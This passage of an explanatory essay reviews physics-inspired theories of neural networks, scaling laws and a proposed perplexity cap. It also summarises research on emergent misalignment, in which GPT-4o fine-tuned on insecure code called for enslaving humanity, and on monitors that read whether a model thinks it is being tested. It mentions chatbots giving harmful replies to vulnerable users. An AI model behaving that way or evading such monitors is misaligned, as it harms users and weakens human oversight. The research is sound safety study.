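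Suppose the first digit is a 1. Either the machine printed its fixed 1, which had a probability of $\tfrac13$, or it printed a random 1, which had a probability of $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac16$. The first possibility is twice as likely as the second, so the machine is now in $S_R$ with probability $\tfrac23$ and in $S_0$ with probability $\tfrac13$. The general rule is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

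where $\eta$ is the old belief state, $\eta'$ is the new one, and $T^{(x)}$ is a table of the probabilities that each hidden state will print the symbol $x$ and move to each other state. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Different belief states can lead to the same guess about the next digit.

| Digits read so far | Belief in $S_0, S_1, S_R$ | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after it is 0 |
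|---|---|---:|---:|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50% | 25% |

The next digit can be predicted equally well without distinguishing these three situations, but the digit after it cannot. Shai and colleagues therefore expected a network trained to predict the next symbol to distinguish them.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about a different hidden state. For some processes, the points that a perfect reader can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues chose such a process, with three hidden states and three symbols, and calculated its fractal. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the symbols alone. At each position in the text, this transformer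 carries 64 numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. If the theory was right, some flat slice through this 64-dimensional space should contain the fractal. Using linear regression, they found a slice that closely matched it.

A regression from 64 numbers to three probabilities has $3 \times 64 + 3 = 195$ adjustable numbers, so it could produce the fractal by overfitting. Shai and colleagues checked for this by fitting the regression on 20% of the inputs, and it still reproduced the pattern on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, which kept the target shape but broke its connection with what the network had read, the regression put every point near the middle of the triangle. The fractal was also missing at the start of training and appeared gradually.

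A second process gave a sharper test of whether the network represents beliefs or only next-symbol guesses. It prints two random bits, then a third that shows whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-symbol guess. Distances between points in the network matched distances between belief states closely ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched distances between next-symbol guesses poorly (0.31). The pattern was not in the last layer and appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers. The theory can accommodate this, because the last layer only has to produce the next guess, but it had not predicted where in the network the beliefs would be.

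This borrowing had an advantage over a second law of intelligence because its source and target share an established fact of the kind Norton asks for. The mathematics of belief updating applies to anything that predicts symbols optimally, and developers train language models to predict symbols. Researchers still had to find out whether training would bring a network close enough to the optimum, and whether the network would store its beliefs in a form that a linear regression could read. The experiment answered both questions for small networks.

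Later work extended this result to other networks and kinds of data. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that researchers have found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time. Transformers read many symbols in parallel, so they cannot simply apply the updating rule step by step. The paper interprets their attention mechanism, which moves information between positions, as a way of building up the same beliefs. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) considers data with several parts. For five independent parts with three hidden states each, a joint belief takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ numbers to describe, while five separate beliefs take ten in total.

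Safety engineers want monitors that read a model's beliefs, such as whether it thinks it is being tested. These experiments give some reason to think such monitors are possible, but one that read only the last layer would have missed the beliefs in the second process. Shai and colleagues could also label each input with the correct belief because they had written the process that generated it, whereas nobody has a hidden Markov model of human writing to supply such labels. Even a monitor that recovered a model's beliefs would not show how the model would act on them.

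### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, who trained as a physicist, proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 with Fernando Pereira and William Bialek. It describes the best summary $T$ of an input $X$, such as a photograph, for someone who wants to know $Y$, such as which animal is in it. The best summary minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

The mutual information $I(X;T)$ is the number of bits of information that the summary $T$ contains about the input $X$, and $I(T;Y)$ is the number it contains about the answer $Y$. A good summary keeps $I(T;Y)$ high and $I(X;T)$ low. $\beta$ sets the trade-off between them, and it enters the solution just as the inverse of temperature enters the equations for a gas.

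In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby treated each layer of a neural network as a summary of this kind. They trained small networks on an artificial task with 4,096 possible inputs and tracked how much information each layer held about the input and about the answer. The layers gained information about the answer in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. They called this loss compression, attributed it to the randomness in stochastic gradient descent, and thought it explained why networks do well on new examples.

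Andrew Saxe and colleagues tested all three in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). The original networks used tanh neurons, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. Most modern networks use neurons whose output is zero for negative inputs and rises without limit for positive ones. When Saxe and colleagues switched to these, the compression phase disappeared.

This can happen in a single neuron. To calculate mutual information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. Take four equally likely inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2, and multiply them by a weight of 0.5. The tanh outputs are about −0.76, −0.46, 0.46 and 0.76, which fall into four bins and so give 2 bits of information about the input. Training tends to increase weights. At a weight of 5, the outputs are all within 0.0001 of −1 or 1, so they fall into only two bins and give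 1 bit. The neuron appears to have compressed its input, because its output has levelled off. A neuron whose output has no upper limit gives 0, 0, 0.5 and 1 at a weight of 0.5, and 0, 0, 5 and 10 at a weight of 5, so it distinguishes the same inputs as before.

Saxe and colleagues also found evidence against the other two points. They trained networks on all the data at once, which removes the randomness, and the tanh networks still compressed. They also studied simple linear networks, for which they could calculate the information exactly, and found some that did well on new examples without compressing. Networks did discard parts of the input that were irrelevant to the answer, but they did this while learning the task, not in a separate phase.

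Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during the paper's public review that its measurements of information were poor, and that the unlimited neurons also compressed under a better method. Their objection to the measurements was reasonable. If a network always gives the same output for the same input, and each of the 4,096 inputs produces a slightly different pattern of activity, then that pattern identifies the input and the true mutual information is always 12 bits. Any measured change comes from the choice of bins. Ivan Chelombiev and colleagues (2019) used bins that adapt to the network's activity and found compression in some networks of both kinds. The results varied widely between random starting points, and compression was linked to performance on new examples only in the last layer. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) added noise inside the network so that the information was well defined,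 and traced compression to inputs of the same class clustering together.

The evidence still supports the much weaker claim that some networks compress under some measurements. The borrowed theory failed respectably, because it was testable: in 2018 Saxe and colleagues ran an experiment whose result it had ruled out. Nobody can do this with ethical entropy as Fadli defines it. Developers have no good reason to treat a compression phase as a sign that a model will behave well on unfamiliar inputs. They may still train a model with a penalty on $I(X;T)$, but the case for doing so depends on how well the resulting model performs.

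### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) introduces as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep neural networks. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one setting of the parameters. It keeps all of them in play and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. The total weight of a region of settings depends on how well its best point fits, and on how many nearby settings fit almost as well. Watanabe showed that, for a large number of data points $n$,

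$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $L$ is the average loss (error) at the best point in the region, and the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is small when many nearby settings do almost as well. $F$ is the negative logarithm of the region's weight, so the learner prefers the region with the lowest $F$. Physicists would recognise it as a free energy, because a substance likewise settles into the state with the best balance between low energy and a large number of possible arrangements.

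Two networks with a single parameter $w$ illustrate what $\lambda$ measures. One has the loss $w^2$ and the other the flatter loss $w^4$. The settings with a loss below 0.0001 cover an interval of length 0.02 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. For a permitted loss $\varepsilon$, the lengths grow as $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, and these exponents are the two networks' learning coefficients $\lambda$.

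Suppose a network can solve a task in two ways. The simple solution has a loss of 0.011 and $\lambda = 5$, and the complicated one has a loss of 0.010 and $\lambda = 20$. With natural logarithms, the free energies are as follows.

| Data points $n$ | $F$, simple solution | $F$, complicated solution | Preferred |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10,000 | 156 | 284 | simple |
| 181,600 | 2,058 | 2,058 | neither |
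| 1,000,000 | 11,069 | 10,276 | complicated |

The two are equal when $0.001\,n = 15\log n$, at roughly 180,000 data points. At 170,000 points the learner favours the simple solution by about 42,000 to 1, and at 200,000 it favours the complicated one by about 20 million to 1. Researchers call this abrupt switch a phase transition, by analogy with freezing or boiling.

Zhongtian Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in tiny networks that compress several features into two dimensions. The solutions are regular polygons, and the theory predicts which polygon a Bayesian learner should prefer as the amount of data grows. Ordinary training moved through the same polygons in the same general direction, from high loss and low $\lambda$ to low loss and high $\lambda$. The agreement is encouraging partly because the theory did not guarantee it. Its formula describes a Bayesian learner that receives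 more data, while ordinary training adjusts a single set of parameters over time.

In language models, researchers have mostly used $\lambda$ to detect change. Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated it throughout the training of a small language model and used its rises and falls to divide training into stages. The model first learned common pairs of tokens (the fragments into which it divides text), then longer phrases, then how to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024) discusses a refined version that can measure one part of a network at a time, which helped researchers find a "multigram circuit" that they had not known about. Einar Urdshals and colleagues (2025) found that estimates of $\lambda$ were closely related to how far they could compress the Pythia models, a family of openly published language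 models. These results show that $\lambda$ tracks complexity, but not that free energy determines what a model learns.

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise, meaning why they succeed on examples they have not seen. Skalse argues that it leaves out factors needed to predict which solutions a network prefers. Suppose a network were designed so that an enormous number of settings produced the same needlessly complicated rule. That rule would have a low $\lambda$, and a Bayesian learner would favour it whenever it fitted the data, even if it did badly on new examples. Real networks apparently have more settings for sensible rules than for needlessly complicated ones, but this is a fact about the networks that does not follow from Watanabe's formula.

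In the discussion of Skalse's *My criticism of singular learning theory*, one defender replied that knowing the theory removes much of the mystery, even though some steps still lack a satisfactory mathematical treatment. The defender also thought that choosing models by their error on test data resembles choosing them by a quantity that Watanabe's theory does calculate. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam whose comment was also part of the debate, thought the two sides were asking different questions. People who work on deep learning want to know how a network will perform after a finite amount of data, and Foré suggested starting with a table that compares what they want with what the theory currently gives them. Foré's reading seems the fairest, since Skalse is right that the theory does not explain generalisation without further facts about networks, but it can still describe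 learning, as its defenders say.

The gap between finite and infinite data may be the more serious difficulty. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the formula becomes exact as $n$ grows without limit, but argues that in a network with many parameters the errors at realistic amounts of data could be enormous. The problem can arise even with one parameter, as in the loss $w^4 + 0.01\,w^2$. With far fewer than 10,000 data points, the first term dominates at the parameter values that matter, and the learner behaves as if $\lambda$ were about 1/4. With far more, the second term dominates and $\lambda$ is 1/2, which is the infinite-data answer and would mislead anyone who had only a thousand examples.

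*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares AI to steam engines, which it says were dangerous until people understood them scientifically. It argues that making AI safe likewise requires a science that connects training data to the structures inside a model. The history only partly supports this analogy, because inspections and building codes probably did more than thermodynamics to stop boilers exploding. An estimate of $\lambda$ could still help a safety team. If it jumped while the loss fell smoothly, the team would know when to stop and examine the model, but the jump alone wouldn't show whether the model had learned grammar or deception.

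### Scaling laws

Scaling laws predict the loss of a language model before anyone trains it. Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and colleagues reported in 2020 that the loss falls as a power law when developers increase a model's size, its data or its computing power. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave the best-known version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

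$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A fit to more than 400 models gave the estimates $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

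With five constants fitted to known results, this is so far accommodation. The prediction came next. DeepMind's largest language model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and had learned from 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of

$$1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993$$

The last term is by far the larger of the two that developers can reduce, which means that Gopher was too big for its data. With about the same computing power, developers could train a model of 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula gives that one

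$$1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936$$

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which was smaller than Gopher but over four times the size of any model they had used to fit the formula. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test. If it had lost, developers would have had good reason to abandon the formula. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues later found that the published constants fitted the original data poorly and proposed different ones, but kept the equation's form.

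Scaling laws share only the shape of the curve with the physics of critical points. They have proved more useful than many borrowed models that offer fuller explanations, because developers can measure every term except $E$ and check the forecast within months. But no established mechanism explains scaling laws, so developers have little warning of when they will stop working.

### The acceleration of 2026

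In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The losses are log-perplexities, or averages of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

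Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

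A scaling law would lead us to expect the opposite. Researchers often combine size and data into the computing power $C$ used for training and multiply it by an efficiency $g$, which rises as developers find better methods:

$$L = E + \frac{K}{(gC)^{a}} \qquad\qquad -\frac{dL}{dt} = a\,(L - E)\,\frac{d \ln (gC)}{dt}$$

If $gC$ grows by the same factor every year, the last term is constant but $L - E$ shrinks, so the loss should fall more and more slowly. For the loss to fall seven times as fast with the other constants unchanged, the logarithm of $gC$ has to grow at least seven times as fast. If $gC$ had been tripling each year, it would now have to grow about 2,200-fold a year.

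This does not refute the scaling law, which does not predict when models will improve. Hoffmann's formula relates loss to model size and data for one way of building and training a model, and OpenAI has changed its methods several times since 2022. The extra assumption that those changes would keep arriving at a steady pace was wrong. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong member argues that they had not arrived steadily before, either. On this account, OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. Nine months at seven times the old rate would amount to more than five years of progress, which is a lot to attribute to a two-year backlog. However, if those failures had lowered the old rate, it is too low a baseline for this comparison.

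Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also observes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He says OpenAI may not have corrected for a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Loss is averaged per token, so a text with 80 units of total surprise gives a loss of 0.80 when divided into 100 tokens and 1.00 when divided into 80, though the model predicts the text equally well. A coarser tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o could have hidden some progress after GPT-4, but it would not explain a fall that began in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. OpenAI also acknowledges that its set of unseen code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's losses also appear to have fallen faster in 2026, but the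 change is less clear and the two companies used different data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each combination of publicly known methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. A scaling law holds the composition of the data fixed, since $D$ counts tokens regardless of quality. Some improvements may also alter the exponent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. If the gain grows as a power of $C$ between those two sizes, that power is about 0.11, and the exponent of the loss curve is 11% larger.

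If "efficiency" means whatever factor makes the equation match the loss, no result can contradict the scaling law. Growth accounting has a similar problem. A developer can avoid this by training small models with the old method and the new one, fitting a curve to each, and predicting the loss of the next large model before training it. OpenAI and Anthropic have the data to do this. Outsiders see only a loss and a release date, so they can't tell whether the law failed or its constants changed.

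### A limit on loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures partly to support a safety design. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. They could agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until they had reached a certain milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

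A scaling law relates resources to loss, but a safety limit also requires knowing how loss relates to what a model can do. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. That prediction is too vague to test, because almost any striking result would count. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on earth predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

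Pretraining loss is already only loosely connected to capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Techkoll reports that two indexes combining many tests of ability show no acceleration to match the one in OpenAI's losses. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long stretch of output to work through a problem, and that progress in this skill has raised test scores at times when the loss barely changed. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped discover the scaling law. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but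 sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

A limit would also give developers a reason to alter the measurement. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero and so never outputs it. Since $-\ln 0$ is infinite, a single Z in the test makes the model's perplexity infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would notice that trick, but a change in the tokenizer or the training objective might have the same effect while serving an innocent purpose. Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep finding better methods they could not yet use, then advance very quickly if the limit ended or somebody broke it.

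*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models with published parameters, ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of these models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov does not assume, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues still support a cap, preferably together with limits on research into better training methods, because even a delay of uncertain length would give people more time to improve their control of AI.

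## Do sudden changes in AI behaviour follow the physics of phase transitions?

A developer who capped a model's loss would still not know when a dangerous ability would appear, because behaviour can change abruptly while loss falls smoothly. Physicists developed a well-tested theory of abrupt change for substances that freeze, boil or lose their magnetism. Singular learning theory applies it to what a network learns. Researchers have also applied it to the misbehaviour of language models and to how groups of these models reach agreement.

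### A magnet at its critical point

A phase transition is an abrupt change in the large-scale behaviour of a system with many interacting parts. In a piece of iron, each atom acts as a tiny magnet, or spin, and the simplest model lets it point only up or down. The spins tend to line up with one another, while heat knocks them about at random. The magnetisation $m$ is the fraction of spins that point up minus the fraction that point down. If each spin responds to the average of all the others, $m$ settles where

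$$m = \tanh(\beta m)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly the spins line up compared with the disturbance from heat, so it rises as the iron cools. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at zero.

When $\beta$ is below 1, the only solution is $m = 0$, and the iron is not a magnet. Above 1, that solution becomes unstable, and the spins settle mostly up or mostly down. The magnetisation $m$ is 0.50 at $\beta = 1.1$, 0.86 at 1.5 and 0.96 at 2. The critical point is $\beta = 1$, and $m$ is an order parameter, a number that distinguishes the two phases. In this model $m$ grows continuously from zero, though steeply at first. In other transitions the order parameter jumps, as the density of water does when it boils.

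Strictly speaking, only an infinitely large system has a phase transition. In a finite one, as *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains, the quantities that physicists measure usually change smoothly. A piece of iron contains so many atoms that the difference hardly matters, but it does matter for a neural network or a group of 50 agents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore argues that a steep curve is not enough to call a change in a network a phase transition. The change should also get sharper as the network, the data or the computing power grows. The order parameter, the quantity used to track the transition, should preferably not be the test score whose jump it is meant to explain, because the test itself may produce the jump.

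### Thresholds and warnings

If harmful behaviour had a critical point, engineers could measure whatever plays the part of $\beta$ and keep it well below the threshold. They might also get a warning. Suppose that the magnetisation moves towards $\tanh(\beta m)$ at a steady rate. For small $m$, $\tanh(\beta m)$ is nearly $\beta m$, so

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \tanh(\beta m) - m \approx -(1-\beta)\,m$$

and a small disturbance dies away over a time proportional to $1/(1-\beta)$. That time is 2 units at $\beta = 0.5$, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Physicists call this critical slowing down. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) mentions ecosystems, the climate and epileptic seizures among the cases where researchers have used it as a warning sign.

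Slow recovery doesn't always provide a useful early warning. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that it failed to do so for honey bee colonies that collapsed. The equation also predicts a warning only when $\beta$ approaches 1 gradually. If a user tips a chatbot into bad behaviour with one message, there is no time to observe a slow recovery.

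### Emergent abilities

The best-known claim about sudden change in AI, made in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), did not come from physics. The paper called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such jumps might be a mirage. They found that jumps in all-or-nothing scores often disappeared when they measured the same models on a continuous scale (recounted in *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

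The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and each step succeeds independently with probability $p$. The whole task then succeeds with probability $p^{10}$:

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11 \qquad 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35 \qquad 0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

The model improves modestly at each step, while its score on the whole task rises from 11% to 90%. Someone who had tracked its performance on each step could have predicted this rise. The jump still matters for misuse, because an attack that needs ten steps fails if any one step fails. In such a case, Schaeffer's argument undermines the claim that the change was unpredictable, but it gives no reason to think the change is harmless.

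Some jumps persist when the scoring method changes. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers, whatever the scoring method. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. In some cases, training runs that differ only in their random starting points fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without.

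By 2026 researchers had explained a few jumps in detail. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another survey, describes how Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, the parts of a transformer that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. These formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the models' ability to learn from their input improved sharply in the same period. When Olsson and colleagues altered the networks so that the necessary circuit could form more easily, the jump came earlier, and single-layer networks gained an ability they otherwise never developed. This intervention on the mechanism gave strong evidence about the cause without appealing to a critical point.

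Forecasting has made less progress. According to the same survey, Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than usual, and measured how the shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. This let them predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. That range is useful but short, because developers often increase computing power by more than fourfold between generations. In nearly all the other evidence for early warnings, researchers found the jump first and then looked back through saved copies of the model for signs of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

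### Emergent misalignment

The same questions arose about harmful behaviour when training on insecure code led a model to call for the enslavement of humanity. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, which suggests that the model had responded to the apparent intent behind the answers.

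The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* calls the effect a distinct category of phase transition. Its evidence is that the effect behaves differently from grokking, in which a network memorises its examples and then, much later and quite suddenly, learns to handle new ones. But a change can differ from grokking without being a phase transition. When Betley and colleagues followed a smaller model through training, the logarithm of the probability it gave to misaligned answers rose steadily after about 40 steps. They found a stronger effect in larger models, but a physicist testing for a phase transition would look for a change that becomes sharper as the models get larger.

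The usual way of counting misaligned answers can also produce a jump. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and researchers count coherent answers below 30 as misaligned. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. If training lowers the average from 45 to 35, the share of answers below 30 rises from 0.1% to 16%. Another 10-point drop, to 25, raises the share to 84%.

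Physicists have a way to look for transitions without choosing an order parameter first. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) adapted it to AI in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*. They vary one setting, compare the text a model produces just below and just above each value, and mark a transition wherever the difference peaks. When they asked a model whether a number was larger than 42, the difference peaked at about 42, as it should for a model that can compare numbers. When they gave the Pythia models a bare number, it peaked between 2020 and 2021, probably because Pythia's tokenizer stores numbers up to 2020 as one token and larger ones as two.

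This is an abrupt change, but it has nothing to do with many parts acting together. It counts as a phase transition for Arnold and colleagues because they define the term as any sudden shift in a system's qualitative behaviour. They also found a place where the physics itself breaks down. In a physical system at temperature $T$ (with energy in suitable units), the heat capacity is

$$C = \frac{\text{variance of the energy}}{T^2}$$

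which is never negative. The corresponding quantity for a language model can be negative. A physical system's temperature governs its whole state at once, whereas a language model applies its "temperature", a setting for how random its choices are, to one token at a time. Theorems that rely on the physical formula therefore do not carry over to whole texts.

In 2025, two of the team, Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch, looked for order parameters for emergent misalignment. The method of comparing outputs is a convenient detector because it needs no theory of misalignment, but without a theory it cannot predict when the change will happen. It needs text from both sides of the transition and locates the change from that data, much as fitting a curve would.

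Edward Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that emergent misalignment came with a sharp transition inside the model. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this by training a model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned, and the direction of its internal changes turned suddenly once, about 200 steps into the first round. But this turn did not coincide with a change in behaviour, and it did not recur in later rounds. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to remove the misalignment permanently. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. They studied only one model, so their results don't show that the transition Turner and colleagues reported was an illusion,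 but it is too early for engineers to base a warning system on it.

It may be possible to forecast misalignment without any physics. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before the narrow fine-tuning. From that activity, they could predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

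*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a narrower physics-style account, unrelated to harmful behaviour, that separates its forecasts from its fit fairly well. It considers how a small model learns individual sentences. Each sentence is assigned a number $G_{\max}$, which is multiplied by the learning rate. The model should learn the sentence suddenly if the product is above some threshold, and gradually if it is below. The model learned one sentence gradually at a product of 6.1 millionths and suddenly at 9.1 millionths, which fixed the threshold at about 7 millionths. This single value then correctly sorted every sentence in the experiment into sudden or gradual learning. Researchers have to measure the threshold afresh for each model, so the account cannot yet predict how a new model will behave before that measurement.

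### A formula for when an answer turns bad

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have made the boldest claim to forecast misbehaviour. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), they derived a formula for the point at which an answer that begins well turns bad. They analysed a simplified version of one attention head, the basic unit of a transformer's attention mechanism.

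Each word is a vector, and the dot product of two vectors is large when they are long and point the same way. The head averages the words so far, giving each one a weight of $e^{x \cdot y}$, where $x$ is that word and $y$ is the latest word. It then outputs the word whose vector has the largest dot product with the average. Let $P$ stand for a neutral prompt, $G$ for a good word and $B$ for a bad one. After $n$ good words, $B$ draws level with $G$ when

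$$e^{P\cdot G}\;P\cdot(G-B) \;=\; n\,e^{G\cdot G}\;G\cdot(B-G)$$

The left side is the prompt's pull towards good words, and the right side is the pull of the good words already written towards bad ones. Solving for $n$ gives the tipping point:

$$n^* = e^{(P-G)\cdot G}\;\frac{P\cdot(G-B)}{G\cdot(B-G)}$$

Suppose $P\cdot G = 2$, $P\cdot B = 1$, $G\cdot G = 1$ and $G\cdot B = 1.1$. Then $n^* = e \times 1/0.1 \approx 27.2$, so the answer turns bad after 28 good words. If $G\cdot B$ were 0.9, each good word would favour another good word and the answer would never turn.

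Johnson and Huo derived all of this in advance and fitted no constants, which is rare for borrowed models. But in 2025 they checked the formula only against a numerical run of the same simplified head. As they point out, the formula is exact and will always agree with such a run, so the test could not fail. It also involved no actual language model. Later that year, in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, Johnson and Huo (2025) described the head as a system of interacting spins. The derivation does not need the spins, however. The sudden change comes when one score overtakes another, which can happen with very few parts, so even a successful test of the formula would not be evidence that AI has phase transitions like a magnet's.

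The first real test came in February 2026, in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026). It used six small models and three loaded questions, such as whether the earth is flat. For each question, Johnson and Huo averaged the vectors of six phrases to represent good answers and another six to represent bad ones, using the same phrases for every model. In 16 of 18 cases, the formula correctly forecast whether the answer would turn bad at once or later.

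The score of 16 out of 18 is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Johnson and Huo report, always answering "at once" would have been right in 13 of the 18 cases. A method that is right 72% of the time will get at least 16 out of 18 by luck about 9% of the time, and the cases are not independent, since they share three questions. The researchers also let the model produce one token and added it to the prompt before each forecast, so when an answer is bad from the start, the forecast has already used part of that answer.

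*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, May 2026) added a model with 12 billion parameters and reported 19 correct forecasts out of 21. The other six models are the same as before, so the new model seems to have contributed three cases, all correct. The paper compared the total with a coin toss, which is easier to beat than always forecasting "at once".

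The same paper offers a much larger test, on 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who had reported psychological harm. Replies were more likely to be harmful when a larger share of the conversation so far had been harmful (odds ratio 4.7) and when the user's last message was harmful (2.7). The length of the conversation made almost no difference (1.04). Johnson and Huo say this confirms predictions they had posted eleven months before the data came out, but the main text of the April 2025 paper is about a single response and does not state these predictions.

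An ordinary account seems to give this ordering easily, although they argue that no rival account does. If some conversations are about delusions and others about recipes, the whole history of a conversation will usually indicate its subject better than the last message does, and its length won't indicate the subject at all. The analysis also used labels for the messages instead of the vectors in the formula, so it tested a consequence that the theory shares with several others.

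### Conventions among language models

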